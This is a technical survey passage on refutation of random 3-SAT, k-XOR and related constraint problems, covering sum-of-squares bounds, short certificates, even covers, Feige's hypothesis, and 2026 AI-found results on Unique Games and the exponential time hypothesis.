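The bounds also determine how strong a refutation can be. Each 1-in-3-SAT constraint requires exactly one of its three literals to be true. A random assignment satisfies 3/8 of the constraints, and at high density no assignment does much better. Picking evenly among the four settings with an odd number of true literals gives a 2-wise uniform distribution, and three of these settings satisfy the constraint. With $n^{1.1}$ constraints, constant-degree SoS certifies that no assignment satisfies much more than 3/4 of them. The certified value stays near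 3/4 until the degree reaches about $n^{0.8}$, then drops directly to about 3/8. With $n^{1.2}$ constraints the drop comes at degree about $n^{0.6}$, and with $n^{1.49}$ at about $n^{0.02}$.

### How to build a fake solution

To prove a lower bound of this kind, one constructs a pseudo-expectation under which every constraint holds. For 3-XOR, we can multiply equations together and see what follows. Kothari and colleagues give an example in which five equations fix a variable:

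$$x_1x_2x_3 = x_2x_4x_5 = x_4x_5x_6 = x_6x_7x_8 = x_3x_7x_8 = 1.$$

Multiplying all five equations cancels every variable except $x_1$, so $x_1 = 1$. The fake average of a product of variables is 1 or −1 if multiplying equations step by step fixes its value without ever producing a product of more than d variables. Otherwise, the fake average is 0.

This rule works only if no derivation of this kind leads to 1 = −1. In a random system, expansion ensures this by the same argument that forces wide clauses in resolution. Any derivation of a contradiction must include a product of more than d variables.

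The fake average of $q^2$ must also be at least zero for every polynomial q of degree at most d/2. Two products of at most d/2 variables belong to the same group if the fake average of one times the other is not zero. The equations make all products within a group equal up to a sign, while two products from different groups multiply to something with fake average zero. So $\tilde{E}[q^2]$ is a sum of squares, one per group, where each square is of a signed sum of q's coefficients in that group.

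The result is a fake solution that satisfies all the equations, even though at a large constant density every real assignment violates nearly half of them. The same construction works for 3-SAT. If we replace each clause with the requirement that an odd number of its literals be true, a fake solution to the resulting 3-XOR system also satisfies the original clauses.

For other types of constraint, which don't come with equations to multiply, Kothari and colleagues start from a (t − 1)-wise uniform distribution over the settings that satisfy each constraint. To get the fake distribution of a small set of variables, they multiply together the distributions of the surrounding constraints that could affect it, then sum out the other variables. They can ignore a constraint that shares few variables with the rest, because the shared variables look like fair coin flips on their own.

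This construction makes the fake average match a real probability distribution on every small set of variables, which is enough against linear programs. SoS also requires squares of polynomials to have nonnegative averages, even when the polynomials involve all the variables. Kothari and colleagues take the products of variables in order and subtract from each the part correlated with earlier ones, which gives new polynomials that are uncorrelated under the fake average. They prove that each new polynomial depends on only a few variables, because otherwise the instance would contain a small cluster of constraints too dense to occur at random. So each new polynomial's square has a nonnegative average, and since the polynomials are uncorrelated, the square of any combination of them does too.

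### Instances that are only partly random

In a random instance, chance picks both the variables in each constraint and the negations. Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar asked how much of this randomness refutation needs. In a semirandom instance, an adversary picks the variables and only the negations are random. In a smoothed instance, the adversary picks the negations too, and then each literal is flipped independently with a small probability, such as 1%.

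Guruswami, Kothari and Manohar proved that smoothed instances are no harder to refute than random ones, up to logarithmic factors. For every ℓ, an algorithm running in time $n^{O(\ell)}$ strongly refutes a smoothed instance with probability at least 99%, given about $n(n/\ell)^{t/2-1}$ constraints. Feige had earlier given a weak refutation of smoothed 3-SAT with about $n^{3/2}$ clauses, but no strong refutation was known.

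The main difficulty is that an adversary can put the same variables together in many constraints, which gives some rows of the matrix far more entries than others. Guruswami and colleagues split the instance into parts whose constraints overlap evenly and refute each part separately. The same analysis yields a theorem on short cycles in hypergraphs.

A short calculation shows why flipping 1% of the literals can be enough. Flipping them has the same effect as choosing 2% of the signs at random and replacing each with a fair coin flip. In 3-SAT, about eight clauses in a million then have all three signs replaced, and these clauses form a semirandom formula. With enough clauses, there is an SoS proof that every assignment violates about an eighth of them, which is about one in a million of all clauses. The algorithm doesn't have to identify these clauses, because it searches for any proof of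 the given degree. However, this argument certifies only that small fraction, and it requires about 125,000 times as many clauses as a semirandom formula would need.

Guruswami and colleagues conclude that worst-case hardness comes from "islands of pathology", surrounded by instances that are about as easy as random ones. If P ≠ NP, Håstad's theorem implies this worst-case hardness for formulas whose number of clauses is proportional to n.

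The theorem applies directly to networks that encode a formula with one ReLU unit per clause. Flipping a literal reverses the sign of a weight and adjusts the unit's constant. If each literal flips with probability 1% and the network has at least about $n^{3/2}$ units (up to logarithmic and large constant factors), SoS can certify in polynomial time that the output stays above a small fraction of the number of units on all 0/1 inputs. Soltanalian's theorem concerns noise too small to change the formula, and it holds for formulas with far fewer clauses. An auditor can't flip signs in a supplier's network to make it easier to certify, because the certificate would then cover a different network.

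### Which randomness matters

For k-XOR, one random bit per equation is enough, namely its right-hand side. Kocurek and Manohar (2025), in *Spectral Refutations of Semirandom k-LIN over Larger Fields*, extended this to linear equations over a finite field with q elements, where each right-hand side is a random element of the field. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of equations needed is

$$n\left(\frac{n(q-1)}{\ell}\right)^{k/2-1},$$

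and the time is $(qn)^{O(\ell)}$. For k = 3 and q = 101, this is ten times as many equations as over two elements. The earlier method translated the equations into XOR constraints and lost a factor of $q^{3k}$, about $10^{18}$ in this case. Kocurek and Manohar also prove a nearly matching SoS lower bound for ℓ up to $n/(q-1)$. It can't hold for all ℓ, because a simpler algorithm needs fewer equations once ℓ exceeds about $n/(q-1)^{1-2/k}$.

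The opposite case has random variables in each constraint but no random negations. Chan and colleagues show that the whole trade-off also holds here, for any finite set of values, if t-wise independence replaces t-wise uniformity. Their matrices rely on a different symmetry, namely that every group of k variables is equally likely to receive a constraint. They also prove lower bounds of the same form as those of Kothari and colleagues. Refutation can therefore work with either source of randomness, although the certified fraction of constraints can differ between the two cases.

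The lower bounds depend on how the constraints are arranged. Grigoriev's argument for XOR works for any right-hand sides, even ones an adversary chose, as long as the constraints spread out well over the variables. Kothari and colleagues likewise require only that the instance have no small, overly dense cluster of constraints, though the only examples they know of are random. So random signs make refutation possible at and above the spectral threshold, while a well-spread arrangement makes it hard for SoS below it.

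### Finding a planted solution

The same trade-off applies to finding a solution hidden in an instance. If one picks an assignment and draws random 3-SAT clauses that it satisfies, each literal agrees with the assignment with probability 4/7, so counting how often each variable appears plain and negated reveals the solution. Choosing the clauses so that these counts balance hides the solution better.

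Basu, Hsieh and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Random Planted CSPs below the n^{k/2} Threshold*, find such solutions in time $n^{O(\ell)}$ from about $n(n/\ell)^{k/2-1}\log n$ constraints, and from fewer if the planting leaves simpler traces. Their algorithm first turns the instance into k-XOR equations, some of them wrong. SoS of degree about ℓ then finds an assignment that agrees with the hidden one on nearly all variables, and a final step corrects the rest. An earlier polynomial-time algorithm certified that the hidden assignment was the best one, up to reversing all its signs, but that approach fails when ℓ grows with n.

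Schmidhuber and Hastings studied k-XOR with a hidden solution and a fixed rate of wrong equations. They proved that a broad class of tests built from products of few right-hand sides can't detect the solution below the same curve, and their result has no logarithmic gap. For refutation, a gap of some power of log n remains between the best algorithm and the SoS lower bound.

Finding a hidden solution becomes harder if an adversary chooses the variables in each constraint. A polynomial-time algorithm can still find the solution from about $n^{k/2}$ constraints. Basu and colleagues leave open whether an algorithm with more time could use fewer constraints in this setting, as is possible for refutation.

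## Short certificates that no known algorithm finds

No known polynomial-time algorithm refutes most random 3-SAT formulas with about $n^{1.4}$ clauses. Resolution refutations of these formulas are superpolynomially long, and SoS needs degree about $n^{0.2}$, up to a logarithmic factor. But these limits apply to particular proof systems, and a certificate can take any form that someone can check quickly. Feige, Kim and Ofek proved in *Witnesses for non-satisfiability of dense random 3CNF formulas* (2006) that almost all random 3-SAT formulas with $cn^{1.4}$ clauses, for a large enough constant $c$, have a polynomial-size certificate of unsatisfiability. Their best method for finding one takes time $2^{O(n^{0.2} \log n)}$.

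### Almost every clause obeys parity

A clause obeys parity under an assignment if one or three of its literals are true. Feige and Ofek's algorithm already used the fact that nearly all clauses must obey parity under a satisfying assignment. The certificate needs an exact limit on how many clauses can violate it, which follows from two numbers anyone can compute from the formula.

The imbalance I is the absolute difference between a variable's plain and negated occurrences, summed over all variables. No assignment makes more than (3m + I)/2 literals true. The other number is the largest eigenvalue λ of an n × n matrix M. Each pair of variables in a clause adds −1/2 to the pair's two cells if both are plain or both negated, and +1/2 otherwise. Let x be an assignment written as a vector of ±1 entries. A clause with both true and false literals contributes 1 to $x^T M x$, and any other clause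 contributes −3. At most (3m + λn)/4 clauses can therefore be mixed.

Feige and Ofek's count of true literals then gives an exact limit for any satisfying assignment. From the total, subtract one for each clause and two more for each of the at least (m − λn)/4 clauses with three true literals. The remainder limits the number of clauses with exactly two, which are the ones that break parity:

$$\frac{3m+I}{2} - m - \frac{m-\lambda n}{2} = \frac{I+\lambda n}{2}.$$

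In a random formula of density Δ, both I and λn are at most about $n\sqrt{\Delta}$. With $n^{1.4}$ clauses, a satisfying assignment could therefore break parity in only about $n^{1.2}$ of them.

### Sets of clauses that can't all obey parity

Take these four clauses:

- $x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$
- $x_1$ or $x_4$ or $x_5$
- $x_2$ or $x_4$ or $x_6$
- $x_3$ or $x_5$ or not $x_6$

With −1 for true, a clause obeys parity if the product of its literals is −1. If all four clauses obeyed parity, multiplying their products would give 1. But every variable occurs twice and cancels, and the single negation makes the result −1. So every assignment breaks parity in at least one clause. Setting every variable to true still satisfies all four as ordinary clauses, but the last clause then has exactly two true literals, which breaks parity.

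Feige and colleagues call a set of clauses inconsistent if each variable occurs in it an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd. A checker only has to count occurrences. The certificate lists t inconsistent sets, with no clause in more than d of them. Each set contains a clause that breaks parity, and one clause can account for at most d sets, so every assignment breaks parity in at least t/d clauses. If

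$$\frac{t}{d} > \frac{I+\lambda n}{2},$$

no assignment can satisfy the formula.

The exponent 1.4 comes from the size of the sets. In a random formula, the expected number of sets of s clauses whose variables pair up is roughly $(C\Delta\sqrt{s/n})^s$ for some constant C. Such sets become plentiful only when s reaches about $n/\Delta^2$. Since the sets share m clauses, t/d can't exceed m/s, which is then about $\Delta^3$. This bound exceeds the $n\sqrt{\Delta}$ permitted exceptions once Δ is above about $n^{0.4}$, so m is above about $n^{1.4}$.

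At that density the sets have about $n^{0.2}$ clauses each. Feige and colleagues use about $n^{1.4}$ sets in total and let each clause belong to about $n^{0.2}$ of them. Disjoint sets would be simplest, but after one has packed $n$ of them, a further random set will probably contain a clause already in use. Most of their proof shows that a typical formula has this many sets, because a large expected number could come from a few exceptional formulas. They discard sets that contain unusually dense clusters of clauses, then show that the number of remaining sets is rarely far from its average.

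With a million variables, ignoring constant factors, the formula has 250 million clauses and the certificate lists 250 million sets of about 16 clauses each. That is four billion clause numbers, or about 16 gigabytes, which an ordinary computer could check.

### Why finding the sets is hard

Feige and colleagues' search method lists every inconsistent set of the right size, then uses linear programming to choose among them. In the example, this means examining about $10^{121}$ groups of 16 clauses. The 2006 paper gives no substantially faster way to find even one inconsistent set.

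Gaussian elimination finds inconsistent sets quickly, but in a random formula the sets it finds typically contain a number of clauses proportional to $n$. Only about $n^{0.4}$ disjoint sets of that size fit into the formula, far fewer than the required $n^{1.2}$.

An algorithm might not need to find the sets. Tzameret considers formulas that contain enough inconsistent sets, and formulas in which some assignment makes nearly every clause obey parity. No formula is of both kinds, and a polynomial-time algorithm that always told them apart could refute random formulas with $n^{1.4}$ clauses, after computing I and λ. Tzameret proves that such an algorithm exists if a certain proof system, which reasons with quadratic equations, has "feasible interpolation". A system has this property if, given a short proof in it that two properties exclude each other, one can quickly compute, for any formula,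 one of the two that the formula lacks. It is not known whether the quadratic system has feasible interpolation.

### Even covers

The inconsistent sets depend on a pattern in how clauses share variables. This pattern can be studied separately as a hypergraph, in which each variable is a point and each constraint is an edge joining its k points. An even cover is a nonempty set of edges that touches every point an even number of times. The four clauses above form one. *Small Even Covers, Locally Decodable Codes and Restricted Subgraphs* (Hsieh, 2024) explains that even covers generalize the cycles of ordinary graphs and correspond to linearly dependent equations modulo 2.

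A graph with many edges must contain a short cycle, and the Moore bound says how short. In 2008 Feige conjectured the equivalent for hypergraphs (a different statement from Feige's hypothesis about refutation). Every hypergraph with more than about

$$n\left(\frac{n}{\ell}\right)^{k/2-1}$$

edges should have an even cover of at most about ℓ log n edges. This is the same curve as the trade-off for SoS. For k = 3 and $\ell = n^{0.2}$, it gives $n^{1.4}$. The conjecture covers every hypergraph, including one that an adversary designed.

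Guruswami and colleagues proved it up to logarithmic factors with Kikuchi matrices. For even k, they set all the right-hand sides to 1, so the matrix describes a graph whose vertices are sets of ℓ variables. Each step in this graph uses one hyperedge, adding those of its k variables that are not in the set and removing those that are. A walk that returns to its starting set has added or removed each variable an even number of times. If it used some hyperedges an odd number of times, those form an even cover.

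If there is no short even cover, every short closed walk uses each hyperedge an even number of times. With random signs, only such walks matter on average, so the largest eigenvalue is as small as it would be with random signs, at most about $\sqrt{D\ell \log n}$ when each row has about D entries. But with every sign positive, the largest eigenvalue is at least D. Both bounds can hold only if D is at most about ℓ log n, which limits the number of hyperedges.

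Two papers from July 2026, *The Hypergraph Moore Bound* and Schmidhuber and Hastings's *A Spectral Proof of the Hypergraph Moore Bound*, removed the remaining logarithmic factors. The second proves that a hypergraph with more than $Cn^{k/2}/\ell^{k/2-1}$ edges has an even cover of at most $A\ell \log(en/\ell)$ edges, with the same constants $A$ and $C$ for every $k \ge 3$.

The theorem also provides many disjoint even covers. If a hypergraph has twice as many edges as the theorem requires, we can repeatedly remove a short even cover until half the edges are gone, because the theorem still applies to the edges that remain. Random negations make about half of these covers inconsistent. Guruswami and colleagues combine this idea with their refutation algorithms to get short certificates for smoothed instances, where an adversary writes the formula and 1% of the literals are then flipped at random.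 With three variables per constraint, these certificates require $n^{1.4}$ constraints, up to logarithmic factors. With four, they require about $n^{1.92}$, compared with $n^2$ for the known polynomial-time algorithms.

All these certificates are weak refutations. *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* points out that each disjoint even cover accounts for only one violated constraint. A strong refutation would need a number of covers proportional to m, so each cover could have only constant size. Hypergraphs are guaranteed to have covers that small only when they have at least about $n^{k/2}$ edges, where polynomial-time algorithms already work.

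### Below $n^{1.4}$ clauses

The counting argument fails below about $n^{1.4}$ clauses, and nobody knows whether some other kind of short certificate exists there. The table of efficient and existential refutations in *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* includes these entries, given here without constant and logarithmic factors:

| Constraints | Number needed | Strength | Kind |
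|---|---|---|---|
| Random 3-SAT | $n^{1.4}$ | weak | existential |
| Random 3-SAT | $n^{1.5}$ | weak | efficient |
| Random k-XOR | $n^{k/2}$ | strong | efficient |
| Smoothed, k variables each | $n^{k/2-(k-2)/(2(k+8))}$ | weak | existential |

Proving that most formulas have no short certificate would also prove NP ≠ coNP, because if NP = coNP, every unsatisfiable formula has a short certificate. So for now there are only conjectures. O'Donnell conjectured that Feige's hypothesis remains true for nondeterministic algorithms, meaning that random 3-SAT formulas with a number of clauses proportional to $n$ usually have no short certificate of any kind. Even if this is true, it leaves open whether short certificates usually exist when the number of clauses grows faster than $n$ but slower than $n^{1.4}$.

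Demi-bits generators, which Rudich introduced in 1997, generalize this idea. Let G be a quickly computable function that turns n bits into a longer string of N bits. Most N-bit strings are not outputs of G. G is a demi-bits generator if every efficient checker that accepts certificates of "y is not an output" for a sizable fraction of all N-bit strings y also accepts one for some actual output.

k-XOR provides a candidate. Fix which variables occur in each equation. Let G take an assignment and a short list of errors, and output the right-hand sides that the assignment produces, with the listed ones reversed. Then y is not an output exactly when every assignment violates more than the permitted number of equations. If that number is a fixed fraction of m, a certificate is a strong refutation. Without the errors, Gaussian elimination would break the generator.

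The main theorem of *Many Proof Complexity Generators Inside One Demi-Bits Generator* turns hardness for many strings into hardness for all of them. Suppose some ordinary proof system has no short proof of "y is not an output" for at least half of all strings y. If we keep a random tenth of the output positions, and this leaves more than n, then with probability at least one half the proof system has no short proof for any string on those positions. There are so many hard strings that every possible pattern on the kept positions usually appears in one of them, and a short proof for the pattern would give a short proof for that hard string. So under this assumption, even someone who can choose the right-hand sides freely can't choose any that have a short proof.

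### Certificates that a developer could supply

The writer of a formula can have a certificate without searching for one. The writer builds groups of clauses in which each variable occurs an even number of times and the total number of negations is odd, then shuffles all the clauses together. If there are enough groups, a list of them completes a certificate. An auditor given the list can check it quickly, but might never find the groups without it. The groups must have more than four clauses, because groups of four would be easy to find by following shared variables. It is still an assumption that nobody can find the larger groups.

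Cryptographers rely on similar assumptions. *Public-Key Cryptography from Different Assumptions* (Applebaum, Barak and Wigderson, 2010) assumes that no efficient algorithm can distinguish an ordinary random graph between a large and a small set of points from one in which somebody has hidden a set S on the large side with only |S|/3 neighbors. If the large side stands for parity equations and the small side for variables, S has three times as many equations as variables, so it must contain even covers, and whoever hid S knows to look for them there.

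By analogy, a developer who shaped a network might hold a certificate that an outside auditor could check but not find. More computing power than the auditor has would not be enough, as the $10^{121}$ groups in the example show. The developer would need to know three things:

- **A complete argument:** why no input in X leads to an output in Y, in steps small enough to check.
- **Its place in the network:** which of the final weights make each step true, after all training has ended.
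- **A sound way to check it:** a procedure that would reject every false certificate, even one from a dishonest developer.

Ordinary training doesn't supply this knowledge. It adjusts the weights to do well on examples, and leaves the developer with the weights, the data and a record of the process. An honest record may be good evidence, but it isn't a certificate. To gain the knowledge, the developer would have to build the network around an argument from the start, or come to understand it well enough afterwards, as researchers attempt when they use such an understanding to prove how well a network performs. The theorems about random formulas don't imply that either is possible for a large language model.

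When a developer's proof is too long to hand over, an auditor can check it by asking randomly chosen questions about it instead of reading it. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (2026) considers a powerful, untrusted machine that stores a huge resolution proof, and an auditor whose time is polynomial in the size of the formula but not of the proof. This removes the need for a short certificate, but somebody still has to produce the long proof, which is infeasible for large random 3-SAT formulas at constant density.

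## Feige's hypothesis and how far to trust hardness conjectures

The lower bounds for resolution and SoS are theorems, but each covers only one kind of proof. Nobody has proved that every polynomial-time algorithm fails to refute random 3-SAT formulas at constant density. Uriel Feige conjectured this in 2002, and much of what theorists believe about the hard region depends on his conjecture or a closely related one. In the autumn of 2026, AI models proved one famous hardness conjecture and refuted several others, so we now have a better idea of how reliable such conjectures are.

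### Two forms of the hypothesis

Barak (2012), in *Truth vs. Proof in Computational Complexity*, gives an exact statement. Take any density d, any ε > 0 and any polynomial-time algorithm that answers "satisfiable" or "unsatisfiable". Once n is large enough, at least one of these holds:

- The algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" on fewer than half of all random 3-SAT formulas with n variables and dn clauses.
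- The algorithm answers "unsatisfiable" on some formula with n variables in which one assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the clauses.

This is the weak form. In the strong form, ε is 0, so the algorithm makes a mistake only if it rejects a fully satisfiable formula. The strong form rules out more algorithms, including any that reject formulas whose best assignment violates a single clause. The names are confusing because strong refutation is hard under the weak form, while even weak refutation is hard under the strong form. Barak prefers the weak form because it also makes sense for 3-XOR. The strong form would be false for 3-XOR, since Gaussian elimination refutes random systems.

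An algorithm that worked at even one density, such as a million clauses per variable, would disprove the strong form. Proving either form looks hopeless for now. Barak thinks current techniques can't do it even assuming P ≠ NP or that factoring integers is hard, so any case for the hypothesis has to rest on indirect evidence.

### From random formulas to approximation

Feige wanted to explain why certain graph problems resist approximation. Nobody had good approximation algorithms for them, but nobody could show that finding one was NP-hard either. Three of the problems were:

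- minimum bisection, which asks for a split of a graph's points into two equal halves with as few edges as possible between them
- densest subgraph, which asks for a given number of points with as many edges as possible among them
- bipartite clique, which asks for equally many points on the left and right sides of a graph, as many as possible, such that every chosen left point has an edge to every chosen right point.

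Feige proved that, under the hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm approximates any of the three arbitrarily well. A simplified argument for bipartite clique shows how a statement about random formulas can imply this. It starts with a random 3-SAT formula with m clauses and a high constant density. The checks in Feige and Ofek's algorithm certify that any satisfying assignment would make all three literals true in at least about a quarter of the clauses. The formula defines a bipartite graph with one left point and one right point for each clause. A left point and a right point are connected unless one of their clauses contains the negation of a literal in the other.

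If a satisfying assignment existed, the clauses in which it makes every literal true would form a bipartite clique with about m/4 points on each side. In a random formula of high density, the largest bipartite clique has only about m/8 points per side. This is because each literal in the chosen left clauses excludes its negation from the chosen right clauses, so one of the two sides uses at most n of the 2n literals. Any set of n literals contains all three literals of at most about an eighth of the clauses.

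An algorithm that always found a clique within a factor of 1.9 of the largest would find at most about m/8 points per side here. This would prove that no clique has m/4 points per side, so the formula is unsatisfiable. If Feige's hypothesis is true, no such algorithm exists. Taking products of the graph with itself increases the gap between the two cases from a factor of 2 to any constant factor.

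Two years later, Khot ruled out arbitrarily good approximation for all three problems under a worst-case assumption about NP. Barak counts this in favor of Feige's hypothesis because Khot confirmed what the hypothesis had predicted, using a different assumption.

### Noisy linear equations

In 2003 Michael Alekhnovich proposed conjectures about random linear equations that imply Feige's hypothesis. In essence, he conjectured that no polynomial-time algorithm can distinguish between two kinds of random 3-XOR systems with a constant number of equations per variable. In the first kind, the right-hand sides are uniformly random bits, while in the second they come from a hidden assignment, with a small fraction η of them flipped.

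A strong refutation algorithm for 3-SAT could distinguish three-variable parity equations with random right-hand sides from equations generated by a hidden assignment, with a fraction η of the right-hand sides flipped. For four of the eight ways of negating an equation's variables, the equation means that an odd number of the resulting literals are true. Picking one of these four ways at random and joining the literals with OR gives a clause that is true whenever the equation holds. If the right-hand sides are random, the clauses form an ordinary random 3-SAT formula, which the algorithm usually refutes. If they come from a hidden assignment, that assignment satisfies at least a fraction 1 − η of the clauses, so the algorithm must not refute the formula. The weak form of Feige's hypothesis therefore follows if the two cases are hard to distinguish. The same argument would prove the strong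 form only with η = 0, but Gaussian elimination can then distinguish the cases, so the argument fails.

Noise defeats elimination because elimination adds equations together, and in a random system it has to combine a number of equations proportional to n. If each equation is wrong with probability 1%, the probability that the sum of 1,000 equations is right exceeds one half by less than one in a billion.

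A 3-SAT formula that passes Feige and Ofek's checks behaves like a noisy system of parity equations, one per clause. A satisfying assignment violates at most about a fraction $1/\sqrt{\Delta}$ of these equations, where Δ is the number of clauses per variable. At 10,000 clauses per variable, the noise is therefore around 1%, ignoring constant factors. Sums of up to about $\sqrt{\Delta}$ equations still carry information. The inconsistent sets in the known short certificates become that small at about $n^{1.4}$ clauses.

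### Barak's case for and against

Håstad proved that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time algorithm for 3-SAT can always find an assignment that satisfies at least 88% as many clauses as the best one. Such an algorithm would be the most obvious way to disprove the hypothesis. At high density, no assignment to a random formula satisfies much more than 87.5% of the clauses, so the algorithm's failure to reach 88% would refute the formula. As Barak admits, Håstad's result is evidence only about worst cases, and random formulas might be much easier.

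Barak also cites the failure of SoS on random formulas and the elegance of the theory that would follow from the hypothesis. Under a generalized version of the hypothesis, a single semidefinite program gives the best certificate for every type of random constraint at constant density. Certifying anything better would take time $2^{n^{1-o(1)}}$, where o(1) shrinks to zero as n grows.

Nobody knows an algorithm that disproves the hypothesis, but Barak wonders how hard people have tried to find one. Physicists and the organizers of solver competitions mostly study densities below about 4.26, where solutions exist. Survey propagation, a method from physics that works very well on such formulas, doesn't seem to apply above the threshold. Barak suggests public challenges based on noisy 3-XOR systems with hidden solutions, like the old challenges to factor large numbers.

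Barak wrote in 2012 that it would be premature to protect state secrets with encryption based on the hypothesis, but that the evidence, though inconclusive, suggested it was true. The hypothesis also has a large safety margin, which Barak doesn't discuss. An algorithm that refutes formulas with 1,000n clauses also refutes formulas with more clauses, because it can ignore the rest. No known polynomial-time algorithm refutes most formulas with even $n^{1.49}$ clauses, so an algorithm that disproved the hypothesis would have to succeed across the whole range where known algorithms fail. A much smaller advance could disprove a conjecture that refutation is hard right up to $n^{1.49}$ clauses.

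### Algorithms that the lower bounds don't cover

An SoS lower bound limits how short a proof of a certain form can be, but an algorithm may use some other form. SoS needs degree proportional to n to refute a random 3-XOR system at constant density, while Gaussian elimination does it in about $n^3$ steps. The gap comes from how each method represents a sum of equations. Elimination stores an equation on half the variables as a row of n bits, like any other equation, whereas SoS represents it as a product of n/2 variables, which only a proof of very high degree can contain.

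Lattice methods also beat SoS on some problems. Suppose each data point has d coordinates and looks random, except that along one unknown direction its value is exactly +1 or −1. The task is to recover these signs. Zadik, Song, Wein and Bruna showed in 2021 that d + 1 points are enough, although SoS lower bounds had suggested that polynomial-time algorithms need many more. Any d + 1 points in d dimensions satisfy a linear relation, whose coefficients we can compute. Along the unknown direction, each point's value is its sign, so the coefficients multiplied by the signs sum to zero. Lattice reduction, a standard algorithm for finding small whole-number relations, then recovers the signs. It needs the coefficients to many digits, and a small amount of noise makes the method fail.

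Both exceptions depend on exact data, so theorists hoped that adding noise would rule out others like them. Hopkins made this hope precise in 2018 with the low-degree conjecture, which concerns tests for hidden structure in random data. A degree-D test computes a polynomial of degree D in the entries of the data and checks whether the result is unusually large. The conjecture covers cases where the ordinary data have independent entries, the hidden structure doesn't depend on how the points are labeled, and some noise is added. Hopkins conjectured that if degree-D tests fail in such a case, so does every algorithm that runs in roughly $n^D$ time.

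Buhai, Hsieh, Jain and Kothari refuted the low-degree conjecture in 2025. They hid a structure in a random graph that tests of degree nearly n fail to detect, but that an algorithm running in time $n^{O(\log n)}$ detects despite the noise. The algorithm relies on decoding methods for error-correcting codes. Dias and Lima also cite counterexamples built from decodable codes in discussing the limits of low-degree evidence. The structure is artificial, and $n^{O(\log n)}$ is not polynomial, so the low-degree method may still correctly predict when natural problems stop being solvable in polynomial time. But it is now a rule of thumb with known exceptions. Schmidhuber and Hastings's lower bound for detecting hidden k-XOR solutions is low-degree evidence.

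In one sense, 3-SAT lacks the algebraic structure that an algorithm could exploit. Multiplying three solutions of a 3-XOR system entry by entry, with −1 for true and 1 for false, gives another solution. This fails for 3-SAT. The clause "$x_1$ or $x_2$ or $x_3$" has three solutions with exactly two true variables, and their product makes all three variables false. A general theorem about constraint problems shows that 3-SAT has none of the operations on solutions that make such algorithms run in polynomial time. Dias and Lima note that the theorem leaves subexponential algorithms open. It also concerns worst cases, so it doesn't rule out exploitable structure in random formulas.

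### The Unique Games Conjecture

In his 2012 essay, Barak also considered Khot's Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns systems of equations of the form $x_i - x_j = b$ modulo a prime p. Khot conjectured that, for large enough p, it is NP-hard to find an assignment that satisfies even 1% of the equations when some assignment satisfies 99% of them. Barak guessed that the conjecture was false and that SoS would solve the problem in reasonable time, mainly because SoS had done well on every instance researchers had designed to be hard.

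An OpenAI model proved the conjecture in September 2026. The proof in the *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) translates any 3-SAT formula, in polynomial time, into a system of this general kind. For any small ε and δ, if the formula is satisfiable, some assignment satisfies at least a 1 − ε fraction of the constraints, and if it isn't, no assignment satisfies more than a δ fraction. Aaronson (2026), in *Talk by Dana Moshkovitz*, reports that the proof has a version in the proof checker Lean. Moshkovitz, who studied the proof with Khot, Håstad and others, says its main innovation is a new code, "Hadamard with a noise test".

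Raghavendra proved, assuming the conjecture, that for every type of constraint a basic semidefinite program gives the best worst-case approximation possible in polynomial time, up to an arbitrarily small error. That theorem now requires only the assumption that P ≠ NP. The corresponding claim for random constraints, in the generalized version of Feige's hypothesis, is still a conjecture.

Feige's hypothesis has the kind of evidence that was missing when Barak guessed wrong about Unique Games. He doubted Unique Games because nobody could find instances that defeat SoS, and such instances must exist if P ≠ NP. For random 3-SAT, we have a specific distribution of instances and a proof that SoS fails on almost all of them.

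### Counting solutions in subexponential time

The exponential time hypothesis, a claim about how fast the time needed to solve 3-SAT grows, was refuted in October 2026. According to Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), a Claude model found the core of the paper's algorithm on October 16, using 14 million output tokens and no human input. OpenAI's model independently found another algorithm. Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, in time $2^{O(n\log\log n/\sqrt{\log n})}$ up to a polynomial factor.

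Dias and Lima explain one version of OpenAI's method with the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$" and "$x_2$ or $x_3$". They write each clause as a polynomial that equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false, then multiply the two polynomials and add up the results over all eight assignments. The total is 5, the number of satisfying assignments. This total is easy to compute, but in a large formula the clauses share variables in so many ways that we can't split the formula into independent parts.

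The method changes the formula gradually until it splits. It replaces $x_2$ with $(1-T)x_2 + Tx_3$ in the second clause only. At T = 0 this is the original formula. At T = 1 the second clause becomes "$x_3$ or $x_3$", which shares no variables with the first, so the total is the product of two separate counts, 3 × 1 = 3. In between, the total is a polynomial in T, here 5 − 2T. Its value of 3 and slope of −2 at T = 1 are enough to recover the original formula's total of 5 at T = 0.

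A large formula needs many such replacements and several values of T. At each value of T, the variables fall into groups, and a clause may depend on other groups only through a few summaries, such as how many variables in a group are true. The algorithm tries every combination of summaries and counts each group separately. Smaller groups need more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires higher derivatives, which take a lot of computation. Balancing these two demands keeps the group size at a slowly shrinking fraction of n. OpenAI's sharpest bound comes from a different method in an appendix, which combines tables of numbers along a network.

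Anthropic's algorithm also uses tables. It sums the product of K tables, each pair of which shares some bits, over every setting of the bits. To do this, it rewrites the tests that two tables agree on their shared bits as sums and differences of simpler terms, then merges groups of tables. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* explains that each round squares the number of tables and multiplies the exponent by a constant factor, which can be as low as $1/\sqrt{2}$. At that factor, j rounds turn two tables into $2^{2^j}$ and divide the exponent by $2^{j/2}$. The $\sqrt{\log n}$ comes from this divisor, which is the square root of the logarithm of the number of tables.

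This slow decline also makes the algorithm useless in practice. The same paper proves that no algorithm in a class containing Anthropic's can beat the best older 3-SAT algorithms on general formulas with fewer than about $2^{6000}$ variables, and better constants won't change that. The $2^{6000}$ figure is an estimate that keeps only the main term of the running time.

### What replaces the exponential time hypothesis

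*ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt introduced in 1990. The paper proves it equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in time $O(2^{n^{1-\varepsilon}})$ for any ε > 0. The new algorithms don't contradict this, because $n/\sqrt{\log n}$ eventually exceeds $n^{1-\varepsilon}$ for every such ε.

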